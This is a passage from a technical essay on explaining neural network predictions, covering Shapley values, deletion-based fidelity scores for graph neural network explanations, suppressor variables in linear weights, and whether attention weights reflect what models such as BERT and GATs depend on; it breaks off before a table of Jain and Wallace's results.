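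Shapley values also depend on what a model should output when a feature is "absent". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two answers. The interventional version fills in absent features with values from the data, ignoring the features that are present. The observational version fills them in with values that fit the present ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional Shapley values gave BMI zero, while observational values gave it a nonzero value because BMI is correlated with features that the model does use. Interventional values therefore describe the model, whereas observational values also partly describe the data.

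### Fidelity scores and the deletion problem

Tests of GNN explanations often measure necessity and sufficiency, and the usual name for the result is fidelity. Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022), in *BAGEL*, a benchmark for such explanations, use a pair of scores. Let $R$ be the part of the graph $G$ that the explanation picks out, $G \setminus R$ the rest, and $f_c$ the model's probability for the class it predicted on the full graph:

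$$\text{sufficiency} = f_c(G) - f_c(R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f_c(G) - f_c(G \setminus R)$$

Suppose a network gives a scan a 0.90 probability of autism. If the explanation alone gives 0.85, the sufficiency score is the difference, 0.05. Despite the name, a lower sufficiency score is better. If the graph without the explanation gives 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and the explanation contains much of what the prediction depends on. Many methods output a ranking instead of a fixed subgraph, so Rathee and colleagues average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Removing the high-attention edges in the Alzheimer's study tested whether they were necessary as a group.

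A deletion test can mislead if the altered graph is unlike any graph in the training data. In the schizophrenia study by Chen, Ke and colleagues, every functional graph kept about 400 edges. An explanation consisting of the top 5% would leave 20 edges, and the network was not trained on graphs that sparse, so whether its prediction survives may not show whether those edges were the right ones. Blanking out a region's connection profile causes the same problem, because it makes the region's activity uncorrelated with everything, including itself. Sundararajan and colleagues saw this problem in image networks, where a score may drop simply because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data, so they abandoned empirical tests and argued from axioms.

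There are partial remedies. Deleting the same number of edges at random, as the Alzheimer's study did, controls for how many edges are removed but not for where they are in the graph. The ten highest-ranked edges might all lead into one node and cut it off, while ten random edges rarely would. For explanations made of features, Rathee and colleagues keep the explanation's values, replace all the others with random draws from the data, and report how often the predicted class stays the same. They say this keeps the altered inputs within the original distribution. Each value does occur in the data, but the combination may be impossible, like a tall adult's height next to a toddler's weight. Shapley values have the same weakness when the absent features are filled in from other people's data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates that when features are correlated, the method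 evaluates the model at some points well outside the training data. A researcher can also retrain the model on the altered inputs so that they fall within its training data, but the result describes the retrained model, which may rely on other features.

A high fidelity score also has to be compared with a baseline. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) tested explanation methods on nine real datasets. They altered each input slightly and measured how much the model's predictions changed when the model received only the parts the explanation marked as important. Random explanations, particularly random sets of edges, did about as well as established methods and sometimes better. A good score on this measure is therefore weak evidence unless random explanations do clearly worse.

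### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Rathee and colleagues measure the two separately. For plausibility, they turned film reviews into graphs and compared the explanations with the words that human readers marked as their reasons for calling a review positive or negative. They object to calling this agreement "accuracy", because a model may reach its answer differently from people.

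The earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cited for their ten autism regions are evidence of plausibility. They make it more likely that the regions are involved in autism, but they can't show that the network relied on those regions. A faithful explanation can also look wrong to experts if the network uses a real pattern that they don't yet know about.

"Faithful" is ambiguous because "importance" is. On "$x_1$ or $x_2$", a method that scores each input zero is faithful to the gradients and to single deletions, while one that scores each input one half is faithful to the contributions, so neither method is wrong. Anyone who claims that attention weights are unfaithful should therefore specify which of these quantities the weights fail to match.

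### What a linear coefficient measures exactly

In the linear model $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is $w_i$ at every input, so the coefficient equals the sensitivity.

The contribution is just as simple. The gradient stays constant along the route from the baseline, so the integral in integrated gradients equals $w_i$ and the result is

$$\phi_i = w_i (x_i - x_i')$$

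Shapley values give the same answer, because adding $x_i$ changes the output by this amount in every order. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) contains a proof for independent features, with the average $E[x_i]$ as the baseline. The interventional version needs no independence. (Lundberg and Lee state the formula too, but they give the leftover constant as $b$. It should be the average prediction, or the contributions won't add up to the output unless the features' average effects happen to cancel.)

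Linear models also largely avoid the deletion problem, because they have no interactions that an unusual combination of values could trigger. Their coefficients are determined by the function they compute, so two linear models that agree on every possible input must have the same coefficients. This isn't guaranteed for nonlinear networks, which can compute the same function with different weights.

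In a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient $w_i$ times its value, so ranking features by $|w_i|$ requires comparable scales. If a model has a coefficient of 0.4 for a region's volume in cubic centimetres, it has a coefficient of 0.0004 for the same volume in cubic millimetres. The contribution is the same because the value is a thousand times larger, but the region could drop from first to last in a ranking by coefficient.

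The usual fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which turns the coefficient into $w_i \sigma_i$. Across the sample, the feature's contribution $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$ has a standard deviation of $|w_i|\sigma_i$, so ranking features by the size of their standardised coefficients ranks them by the typical size of their contributions.

The order of importance can still be different for a single patient. Suppose the standardised coefficients are 0.8 for the amygdala and 0.3 for the insula. A patient who is 0.1 standard deviations above average in the amygdala and 2 above average in the insula gets contributions of 0.08 and 0.6. The insula contributed more to this diagnosis, although it has the smaller coefficient.

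### A large weight on an uninformative feature

The more serious objection to the linear premise has nothing to do with scale. It comes from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, which *NeuroImage* published in 2014. Suppose that one channel of a recording contains the signal of interest $s$ together with a distractor $d$, such as the heartbeat, and that a second channel contains only the distractor:

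$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

If $s$ and $d$ are independent, $x_2$ carries no information about $s$. But the only linear model that recovers $s$ perfectly is $y = x_1 - x_2$, whose weights of 1 and −1 make both channels look equally important. The weight on $x_2$ is needed to subtract the heartbeat, so it is not a fault of training.

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable, meaning that it improves a prediction without being predictive on its own. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. The model therefore gives age a weight even though age is unrelated to the disease.

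The output of $y = x_1 - x_2$ depends on $x_2$ in the sense that changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed changes $y$. But if the patient's heart beats harder, both channels rise by the same amount and $y$ stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues take this as a reason to question the whole idea of a model "using" a feature. That goes a little far, because the effect of editing an input is a well-defined property of the model, even though it isn't a property of the disease.

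Scale explains only part of the problem in these examples. In a second example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, two groups differ by 3 units on average in $x_1$ and not at all in $x_2$, and the noise in the two features has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$. Used alone, $x_1$ has a correlation of 0.83 with the group label and $x_2$ a correlation of 0.04, while the classifier that combines them reaches 0.92. Standardising the features over the whole sample reduces the ratio of $x_2$'s weight to $x_1$'s from 2 to about 0.43. The larger weight is then on $x_1$, but $x_2$ still has a substantial weight that does not reflect a difference between the groups.

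For two features of this kind there is a simple formula. If the noise in them has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the optimal weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that the weight on an uninformative feature can be arbitrarily high, which is true if $s_2$ is tiny. After standardising, the ratio of that weight to the informative feature's weight can't exceed $|c|$ in size. In the two-feature case, weakly correlated noise therefore does limited harm, but strongly correlated noise, such as a heartbeat that dominates both channels, makes the two weights nearly equal in size.

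The methods researchers might use to check the weights have the same problem. In a linear model, integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values multiply the same $w_i$ by the feature's difference from a baseline, so they also assign importance to $x_2$. Deletion tests do too, because removing $x_2$ makes the predictions worse. If a self-interpretable GNN uses a region as a suppressor, its weights and the post-hoc scores may both correctly show that the model relies on that region, but a reader would be wrong to take it for a disease marker.

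### From weights to patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues also offer a correction. A classifier's weights describe how to extract a signal from the channels. What a neuroscientist usually wants to know is how strongly each channel expresses that signal. To find out, write the data the other way round, with the channels as a function of the extracted signal $\hat{s} = w^\top x$:

$$x = a\,\hat{s} + \varepsilon$$

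The vector $a$ is the activation pattern, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the signal doesn't explain, so it has no correlation with $\hat{s}$. Assume all variables have a mean of zero. Multiplying both sides by $\hat{s}$ and averaging over the data removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s}) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})$. Since $\hat{s} = w^\top x$, the covariance on the left is $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. So

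$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

In the heartbeat example, let $s$ have variance $\sigma_s^2$ and $d$ variance $\sigma_d^2$. Then

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \\ \sigma_d^2 & \sigma_d^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_s^2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and dividing by $\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s}) = \sigma_s^2$ gives $a = (1, 0)$. The signal is in the first channel and absent from the second, as it should be.

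The formula also shows when the weights can safely be read this way. If the channels are uncorrelated, $\Sigma_x$ is diagonal and each $a_i$ is proportional to $w_i \sigma_i^2$. If they also have equal variances, the pattern is proportional to the weights. Chan and colleagues' condition that the features share a scale covers the variances but not the correlations. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues say that channels in real neuroimaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

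They tested the correction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid. The signal was in two corners, and a much stronger distractor overlapped it in one of them. The classifiers' weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 when training used no penalty on large weights, and at 0.65 and 0.76 with two common penalties. For the corrected patterns, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99. All the classifiers put large weights on a corner that contained only the distractor, and these weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. A region that is found repeatedly may therefore still be unrelated to the condition.

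The pattern shows where the extracted signal appears, so a poor classifier yields a poor pattern. It also can't separate two brain processes that occur together. It measures each channel's association with the output, not the model's dependence on that channel, so a channel with a weight of zero gets a large value if it is correlated with the output. For ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the outcome, which a researcher could compute without fitting a model. Later work, including *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), extends the idea to nonlinear models.

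### Unstable coefficients

Correlation between features can make their individual coefficients unreliable even when all the features are informative. If two regions have almost identical activity, the models $x_1 + x_2$, $2x_1$ and $3x_1 - x_2$ make almost identical predictions, so the data provide little basis for choosing among them. In a least-squares regression on two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the variance of each coefficient is proportional to $1/(1 - \rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.95, this variance is about ten times what it would be with no correlation. The sum of the two coefficients stays well determined, but the ranking of the two regions may change with a new sample of patients. Kia (2016) says in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding* that high correlations are well known to make brain maps of linear weights hard to interpret.

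A large coefficient can also belong to a feature that the model could easily do without. One measure of importance leaves a feature out, fits the model again and records how far the predictions move. For a linear model, *Feature Importance* (2023) gives this measure as

$$\psi_j = w_j^2\; E\big[(x_j - E[x_j \mid x_{-j}])^2\big]$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the other features. The second factor is the part of $x_j$ that the others can't predict. With two standardised, normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.95, it is about 0.1, so the measure is a tenth of what the coefficient alone would suggest. The other feature takes over most of the work.

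The training method also affects which feature gets the weight. Lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. Elastic Net adds a second penalty that spreads the weight across the group. Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested this on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with an artificial outcome that depended on 40 of those genes. With Lasso, interventional Shapley values recovered fewer of the 40 than observational ones, because they gave no credit to genes that Lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. A gene with a zero coefficient could therefore be one of the causes. Elastic Net spread the credit better, so the choice of penalty changed which genes looked important on the same data.

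### The five senses in one linear model

The heartbeat model shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that $s$ and $d$ both average zero, and that a positive output means "patient" and a negative one means "healthy". One person has $s = -2$ and $d = 3$, so $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and the output is −2, which correctly classifies the person as "healthy". The baseline is (0, 0), and deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

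| Sense of importance | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | −1 |
| Contribution | 1 | −3 |
| Necessity: does deleting it change the diagnosis? | No, the output becomes −3 | Yes, the output becomes 1 |
| Sufficiency: does it give the same diagnosis alone? | No, the output is 1 | Yes, the output is −3 |
| Association with $s$ | Yes | None |

The second channel ties with the first on sensitivity and beats it on contribution, necessity and sufficiency, yet it contains nothing but heartbeat.

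The coefficient alone measures only the quantity in the first row. Multiplying it by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the second row exactly. Necessity and sufficiency also depend on how close the output is to the threshold. Deleting a feature changes the diagnosis only if the feature's contribution favours that diagnosis and is larger than the output's distance from the threshold. Calculating the association also requires information about how the features vary together.

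Chan and colleagues' first premise therefore holds if importance means sensitivity or typical contribution, but not if it means a link to the disorder. Brain-imaging studies tend to switch to the second meaning when they go from "the model gives this region a high weight" to "this region is a candidate biomarker". That step would be unjustified even for a GNN with no nonlinear functions.

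## What nonlinear functions before and after a layer do to its weights

Chan and colleagues attribute the gap between a node's weight and its contribution to nonlinear functions. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025), which deals with microscope images of tissue, likewise attributes the sometimes substantial contributions of low-attention image patches to nonlinear activations. But a weight can differ from a contribution for several reasons, some of which apply even in networks without nonlinear functions.

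### A three-node example

Suppose an attention readout gives nodes A, B and C the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each representation is a single number: 0.5 for A, 2 for B and −4 for C. The layer multiplies each representation by its weight and adds up the terms:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.3 + 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.5$$

One version of the network outputs the sum minus 0.4, and another outputs ReLU(sum − 0.4). Both give 0.1. The table shows how deleting one term and leaving the other two unchanged affects each output.

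| Node | Weight | Representation | Term | Change, linear output | Change, ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

With the linear output, node A has the highest weight but the smallest effect, so the weights give the wrong ranking even without a nonlinear function after the layer. Adding the ReLU changes the ranking of the effects. Deleting A or B takes the sum below 0.4, so the output can only fall from 0.1 to 0. Deleting C raises the sum to 0.9 and the output rises by the same amount as the sum, so C now has the largest effect, although it has the lowest weight.

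A ReLU doesn't always have this effect. If the output were ReLU(sum + 1), the ReLU's input would stay positive whichever nodes were missing, and the changes would be the same as in the linear version. The size of the effect depends on how close the sum is to the point where the function bends.

A sigmoid that turns the final score into a probability does less harm. Because it always increases, it preserves the ranking of two deletions by size of effect if both lower the score. It can reverse the ranking if one lowers the score and the other raises it, but researchers can avoid this by measuring contributions to the score itself.

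### The size and sign of what a weight multiplies

Real representations are vectors. Suppose a linear output layer follows the readout and uses a vector $r$ to turn the graph summary into the score for one class. Leaving out the constant, the score is

$$r^\top \sum_i a_i h_i = \sum_i a_i\,(r^\top h_i)$$

Node $i$ contributes its weight times $r^\top h_i$, which measures how strongly its representation supports that class. The weights are guaranteed to rank the contributions correctly only if $r^\top h_i$ has the same size for every node, which ordinary training doesn't require.

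Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the missing factor in BERT, a language model whose attention layers let every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) receive a message from every other. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded the length of each vector that an attention weight multiplies. These vectors correspond to $Wh_j$ in a GAT. On average across the attention heads, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

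The clearest mismatch involved the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage. It tends to get very large weights, but its weight and its vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The short vectors explain why earlier researchers had found that changing the separator's weights barely affected BERT's predictions. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. A spread of about 22% is also modest, so if one ordinary token has three times the weight of another, it will usually have the longer term too. The weights were misleading mainly for particular kinds of token. Whether some brain regions behave like separators has to be tested empirically, because it can't be determined from the weights alone.

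BERT also seems to discount common words by giving them shorter vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's rarity and the length of its vector, but only 0.06 between its rarity and its attention weight, so a map of the attention weights would show almost none of this discounting.

Like softmax weights, vector lengths don't show whether an input supports or opposes a prediction. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives an example from a model that classifies collections of handwritten digits. In one collection, attention and a separate attribution method both singled out the 9s, but only the attribution method showed that they supported class two and counted against class zero.

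The same problem can affect medical images. *Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) discusses models that divide a tissue slide into patches and use attention to combine them. A patch of benign tissue that looks like cancer may get a high weight because it is evidence against cancer. Each patch also has a single weight for all classes, while $r$ is different for each class, so the weight can't show which diagnosis the patch supports.

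*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) tested whether the input with the largest explanation score pushes the prediction in the direction that the score's sign implies. Raw attention was among the worst performers, which is unsurprising because its scores can have only one sign. Methods that combined attention with gradients did much better.

### Mixing before the layer

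By the time a layer weights the nodes, message passing has already blended their inputs, with or without activation functions. Xiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State–Niche Correlation*, write $L$ rounds of linear message passing as

$$H^{(L)} = A^L X W$$

where $X$ holds the raw features, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $A$ describes how each node combines its neighbours. The entry of $A^L$ in row $i$ and column $k$ adds up all the routes of $L$ steps by which node $k$'s input reaches node $i$.

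For example, take three nodes in a chain, 1–2–3, and let each node average its own value with those of its neighbours. After two rounds, 5/12 of node 1's representation comes from its own input, 5/12 from node 2's and 2/12 from node 3's. If a readout then gives the three nodes weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the coefficients of the raw inputs are

$$(0.7,\ 0.2,\ 0.1)\begin{pmatrix} 5/12 & 5/12 & 2/12 \\ 5/18 & 8/18 & 5/18 \\ 2/12 & 5/12 & 5/12 \end{pmatrix} \approx (0.36,\ 0.42,\ 0.21)$$

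Node 1 has by far the largest weight, but the output depends most on the input of node 2, which lies between the other two and feeds into both.

In a linear network, a researcher can correct for the mixing exactly with this multiplication. Activation functions between the rounds generally make that impossible, because each input's share then changes from scan to scan and no single matrix describes it.

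Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, apply a similar correction to GATs. They start from the node whose prediction they want to explain and trace every path by which an edge's message can reach it. In one of their examples, a two-layer GAT makes a prediction for node 27, and the edge from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The second-layer message reaches the prediction directly and counts for 0.25. The first-layer message arrives at node 27 and then has to pass through node 27's link to itself, which also has a weight of 0.25. The edge's score is therefore

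$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.475$$

The usual practice is to average an edge's weights over the layers, which would give 0.575 here. This average can be much less accurate for a distant edge. Suppose an edge two steps away from node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average is 0.9, but only its first-layer message can reach node 27, and a second-layer weight of 0.25 on the edge into node 27 would reduce the path product to 0.225. Path products account for where a message goes but not for the size and sign of the values it carries.

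Mixing doesn't necessarily make a node's label meaningless. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much of each BERT representation comes from the token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. The sentences had 58 tokens on average, so an equal split would give each token less than 2%. Even in the last two layers, the original token was still the largest contributor in about 70% of cases. Using a learned linear map, they could also match 93% of the final representations to the right token.

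A row labelled "thalamus" might similarly contain more of the thalamus than of any other single region, while most of its content comes from the other regions combined. BERT probably preserves identity better than many GNNs, because each of its layers adds a token's old representation to the new one. A GNN that averages over a fully connected brain graph without this shortcut could blend the regions much more.

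### Interactions after the sum

Once a layer has added up its messages, a nonlinear function can create effects that belong to no single node. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\sigma(x) = x^2$ and two messages:

$$\sigma(m_1 + m_2) = m_1^2 + 2m_1m_2 + m_2^2$$

If the messages are 3 and 1, the output is 16. The first message alone contributes 9 and the second alone contributes 1. The other 6 appears only when both are present. Shapley values split the 6 equally, which gives the messages 12 and 4. That is a reasonable convention, but the function doesn't determine the split.

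The ReLU in the three-node example creates interactions too. The output is 0 with only node A's term present, 0.2 with only B's, and 0.5 with both, so the interaction between A and B adds 0.3. Over all combinations of terms, the Shapley values are about 0.08 for A, 0.18 for B and −0.17 for C. B therefore matters most by Shapley value, while C matters most when terms are deleted one at a time. Neither method ranks A first, although A has the highest weight.

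*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in some GNNs, a group of nodes can interact only if some node has all of them within $\ell$ steps, where $\ell$ is the number of rounds of message passing. The proof covers GNNs that follow message passing with a plain sum or average of the nodes and a linear output layer. In these GNNs, a node's final representation depends only on inputs within $\ell$ steps of it, and the output just adds up these representations. For one molecule of 30 atoms, using this result cut the number of model runs needed for exact Shapley values and interactions from about a billion to 7,693.

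The limit disappears if the layers after the sum are nonlinear. Muschalik and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer GNN to recognise molecules that cause genetic mutations, one with a linear readout and the other with a small nonlinear network as its readout. They performed comparably, and both relied on the nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms), which chemists associate with mutations. But the nonlinear readout produced substantially different interactions, including some between atoms too far apart to exchange messages.

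The theorem also doesn't cover attention readouts, because the softmax makes every node's weight depend on all the other nodes. So a learned pooling weight can create interactions across the whole graph by itself. The theorem also rules nothing out in a fully connected brain graph, because every region is one step from every other.

Some of these interactions are what a model should learn. In a molecule containing a benzene ring, the largest positive interaction that Muschalik and colleagues found was among all six of the ring's carbon atoms. One weight per atom can highlight those six atoms but can't show that the model needs them together. A brain network that responds to a combination of regions would present the same difficulty.

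### When the weights depend on the input

A regression coefficient stays the same when a feature changes, whereas an attention weight may not. Changing a node's representation therefore affects the weighted sum both directly and through the weights. If representations are single numbers and $g$ is the weighted sum, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial h_i} = a_i + a_i\, s_i\,(h_i - g)$$

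where $s_i$ is the rate at which node $i$'s attention score rises with $h_i$. The first term is the weight, just as in a linear model. The second reflects the fact that a higher score shifts weight towards node $i$, which raises the sum if $h_i$ is above the weighted average and lowers it otherwise.

If the score of each of the same three nodes is its value plus a number computed from its other features, every $s_i$ is 1, and the derivatives are 0.6 for A, 0.75 for B and −0.35 for C. Node C's derivative is negative although its weight is positive. Raising C's value from −4 to −3.9 also raises its weight, and because the value is still very negative, the sum drops from 0.5 to about 0.46.

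This also causes problems for attribution methods that multiply each input by its gradient. Researchers usually want the scores to add up to the output, which is called conservation. In the example, the scores are 0.3, 1.5 and 1.4, which add up to 3.2 instead of 0.5. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that two components of the transformer, the type of network BERT is, significantly break conservation. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) identifies them as attention and layer normalisation, a step that rescales each representation. The 2024 paper treats the attention weights as constants when computing the gradients, which leaves the predictions unchanged. In the example, this brings the scores back to 0.3, 0.6 and −0.4, which add up to 0.5.

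The repaired scores describe how the sum divides among the nodes, given the weights the network computed. They leave out each node's effect on those weights, which can be large. Deleting node A itself, rather than only its term, makes the softmax redistribute A's weight to B and C, whose weights become 0.75 and 0.25. The new sum is $0.75 \times 2 - 0.25 \times 4 = 0.5$, the same as before, even though A had the highest weight, because A's representation equals the weighted average. Deleting C raises the sum by 0.5, compared with 0.4 when the other weights stay fixed.

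### Different weights with the same output

If nothing fixes the scale of a weight, a network can double it, halve the representation it multiplies, and produce the same output. This is fairly harmless when all nodes share one transformation, because every weight then has to change by the same factor, which preserves their ranking. It is more serious when each node has its own transformation. Suppose a network gives each brain region a learned weight $s_i$ and a separate matrix $W_i$, and only the product $s_i W_i$ affects the output. Weights of 0.9 for the amygdala and 0.1 for the insula could then be swapped, reversing their ranking without changing any prediction, if the amygdala's matrix grew ninefold and the insula's shrank by the same factor.

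A ReLU between the two factors doesn't prevent this, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for any positive $c$. In *Are GATs Out of Balance?*, Mustafa, Bojchevski and Burkholz (2023) studied GATs with activations of this kind. They proved that, for each hidden unit, a certain difference between the squared sizes of its incoming and outgoing parameters stays constant during training if the steps are infinitesimally small. In practice, it stayed nearly constant at ordinary step sizes. The starting values therefore largely determine how a GAT divides scale between one layer and the next. A penalty on large parameters would shift the balance, but for reasons unrelated to which inputs matter.

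The softmax fixes the scale of a GAT's attention weights but not the scale of its representations, so vector length can be a misleading guide to importance. Suppose two neighbours have the transformed vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2). Multiplying the first feature by 10, and dividing the parameters that later use it by 10, changes the lengths from 1 and 2 to 10 and 2 without affecting any prediction. The product $r^\top h_i$ in a linear output layer stays the same, because the entry of $r$ that multiplies the first feature is divided by 10.

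Weights that sum to 1 can also have alternatives. In the three-node example, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give

$$0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-4) = 0.5$$

which is the sum that 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gave, but B now has the highest weight. Brunner and colleagues proved that such alternatives generally exist for an attention head when the number of tokens exceeds the length of the vectors it averages by more than one. A readout over 200 brain regions with 64 numbers per region would meet that condition. A GAT head in a sparse graph, where each node has perhaps nine neighbours, usually wouldn't.

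Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, the remaining attention to the separator token no longer peaked in the middle layers, which agrees with Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of vector lengths.

The proof identifies which weights would yield the same average for a given set of vectors, but a real network has to compute its weights from the input and may be unable to produce the alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) examined this computation and found that whether the output determines the softmax weights depends heavily on the size of the key vectors, which the network uses to calculate its attention scores. Alternative weights are therefore possible, but their mathematical existence doesn't show that a retrained network would produce them.

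### Nonlinear functions before and after the sum

The paper by Xiao and colleagues also contains the most direct reply to the idea that nonlinear functions on either side of a layer spoil its explanation. An appendix defends GITIII-scale, their model of how neighbouring cells influence a cell's gene activity in tumours. For each neighbour $j$ of cell $i$, a deep nonlinear network $F$ takes in the features of the two cells, the distance between them and whether they touch. From its output, the model calculates an attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and a value $v_{ij}$ for each gene. The prediction $\hat{z}_i$ for a gene is the sum of their products:

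$$e_{ij} = F(x_i, x_j, d_{ij}, c_{ij}), \qquad I_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\, v_{ij}, \qquad \hat{z}_i = \sum_j I_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance and $c_{ij}$ records contact. However complicated $F$ is, the terms $I_{ij}$ add up exactly to the prediction, because that is how the model computes it. The split would fail if a nonlinear function acted on the sum. The difference comes down to the order of two operations:

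$$\sum_j \sigma(m_j) \quad \text{compared with} \quad \sigma\Big(\sum_j m_j\Big)$$

With the messages 3 and 1 and the squaring function, the version on the left gives $9 + 1 = 10$, where each term comes from one neighbour. The version on the right gives $(3 + 1)^2 = 16$, which includes a 6 that depends on both neighbours. Among continuous functions, only those of the form $\sigma(x) = cx$ give the same result in both orders for all messages. Javed and colleagues had already proposed the same change of order for tissue slides in 2022.

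This corrects the third premise of the original argument, in which Chan and colleagues treat nonlinear functions before and after the layer alike. Before the layer, a nonlinear function applied to each node separately leaves an exact split by node intact. Mixing between nodes blurs that split, even if the mixing is only linear message passing. After the layer, nonlinear functions of the combined sum cause the problem. It would be more accurate to say that many self-interpretable GNNs mix their nodes before the layer, apply nonlinear functions to the sum afterwards, or do both.

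Chan and colleagues' conclusion still holds after this correction, because the exact contribution in GITIII-scale is the product $\alpha_{ij} v_{ij}$, not the weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Ranking the neighbours by attention alone could still get the order wrong, as with nodes A, B and C. It is therefore fair to say there is "little guarantee" that a higher weight means a greater contribution, even in a network with no nonlinear function after the sum. Their premise is too broad in one respect and leaves out the product, which is the simplest reason for the conclusion.

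The softmax makes each term in GITIII-scale depend on the other neighbours, which Xiao and colleagues acknowledge by describing a term as a cell's contribution in the context of its neighbourhood. Removing that cell would change the other terms too, so its term doesn't predict the effect of removing it. The sum also doesn't show which of the neighbour's genes was responsible, because the features of both cells interact freely inside $F$.

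Additivity also restricts what a model can express. If each term depends on one neighbour alone, the sum can't represent a signal that works only when a second type of cell is present. The softmax allows some dependence between neighbours, but Xiao and colleagues still added a second, non-additive output to capture combinations.

Their defence applies only to networks built this way. Yan and colleagues' depression classifier, for instance, does both things that prevent the split, so neither its pooling scores nor their products with the representations divide the diagnosis exactly by region.

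## How closely attention weights track what the model depends on

Small examples prove that an input can have a high weight and yet contribute little, but only tests on trained networks can show how often this happens. Language researchers debated such tests in detail before graph researchers did, and most of the difficulties they met also arise with graphs.

### Attention and gradients in text models

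Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained attention models on texts such as film reviews, tweets about medicines and hospital discharge summaries. In each model, an encoder turns a text of $T$ words into one vector per word, an attention layer averages the vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

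Here $h_t$ is the vector for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ is a learned vector, and $\sigma$ converts the score into a probability. An attention readout over the nodes of a graph has the same form.

If the weights explain the predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Jain and Wallace used the size of the gradient for the word and the change in the output when they left the word out. They compared the attention ranking of the words with the ranking from each measure using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

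The table gives average values of τ for five of their tasks. A BiLSTM encoder reads the text in both directions, so the vector for each word also contains information about the other words. The encoder in the last column processes each word separately.

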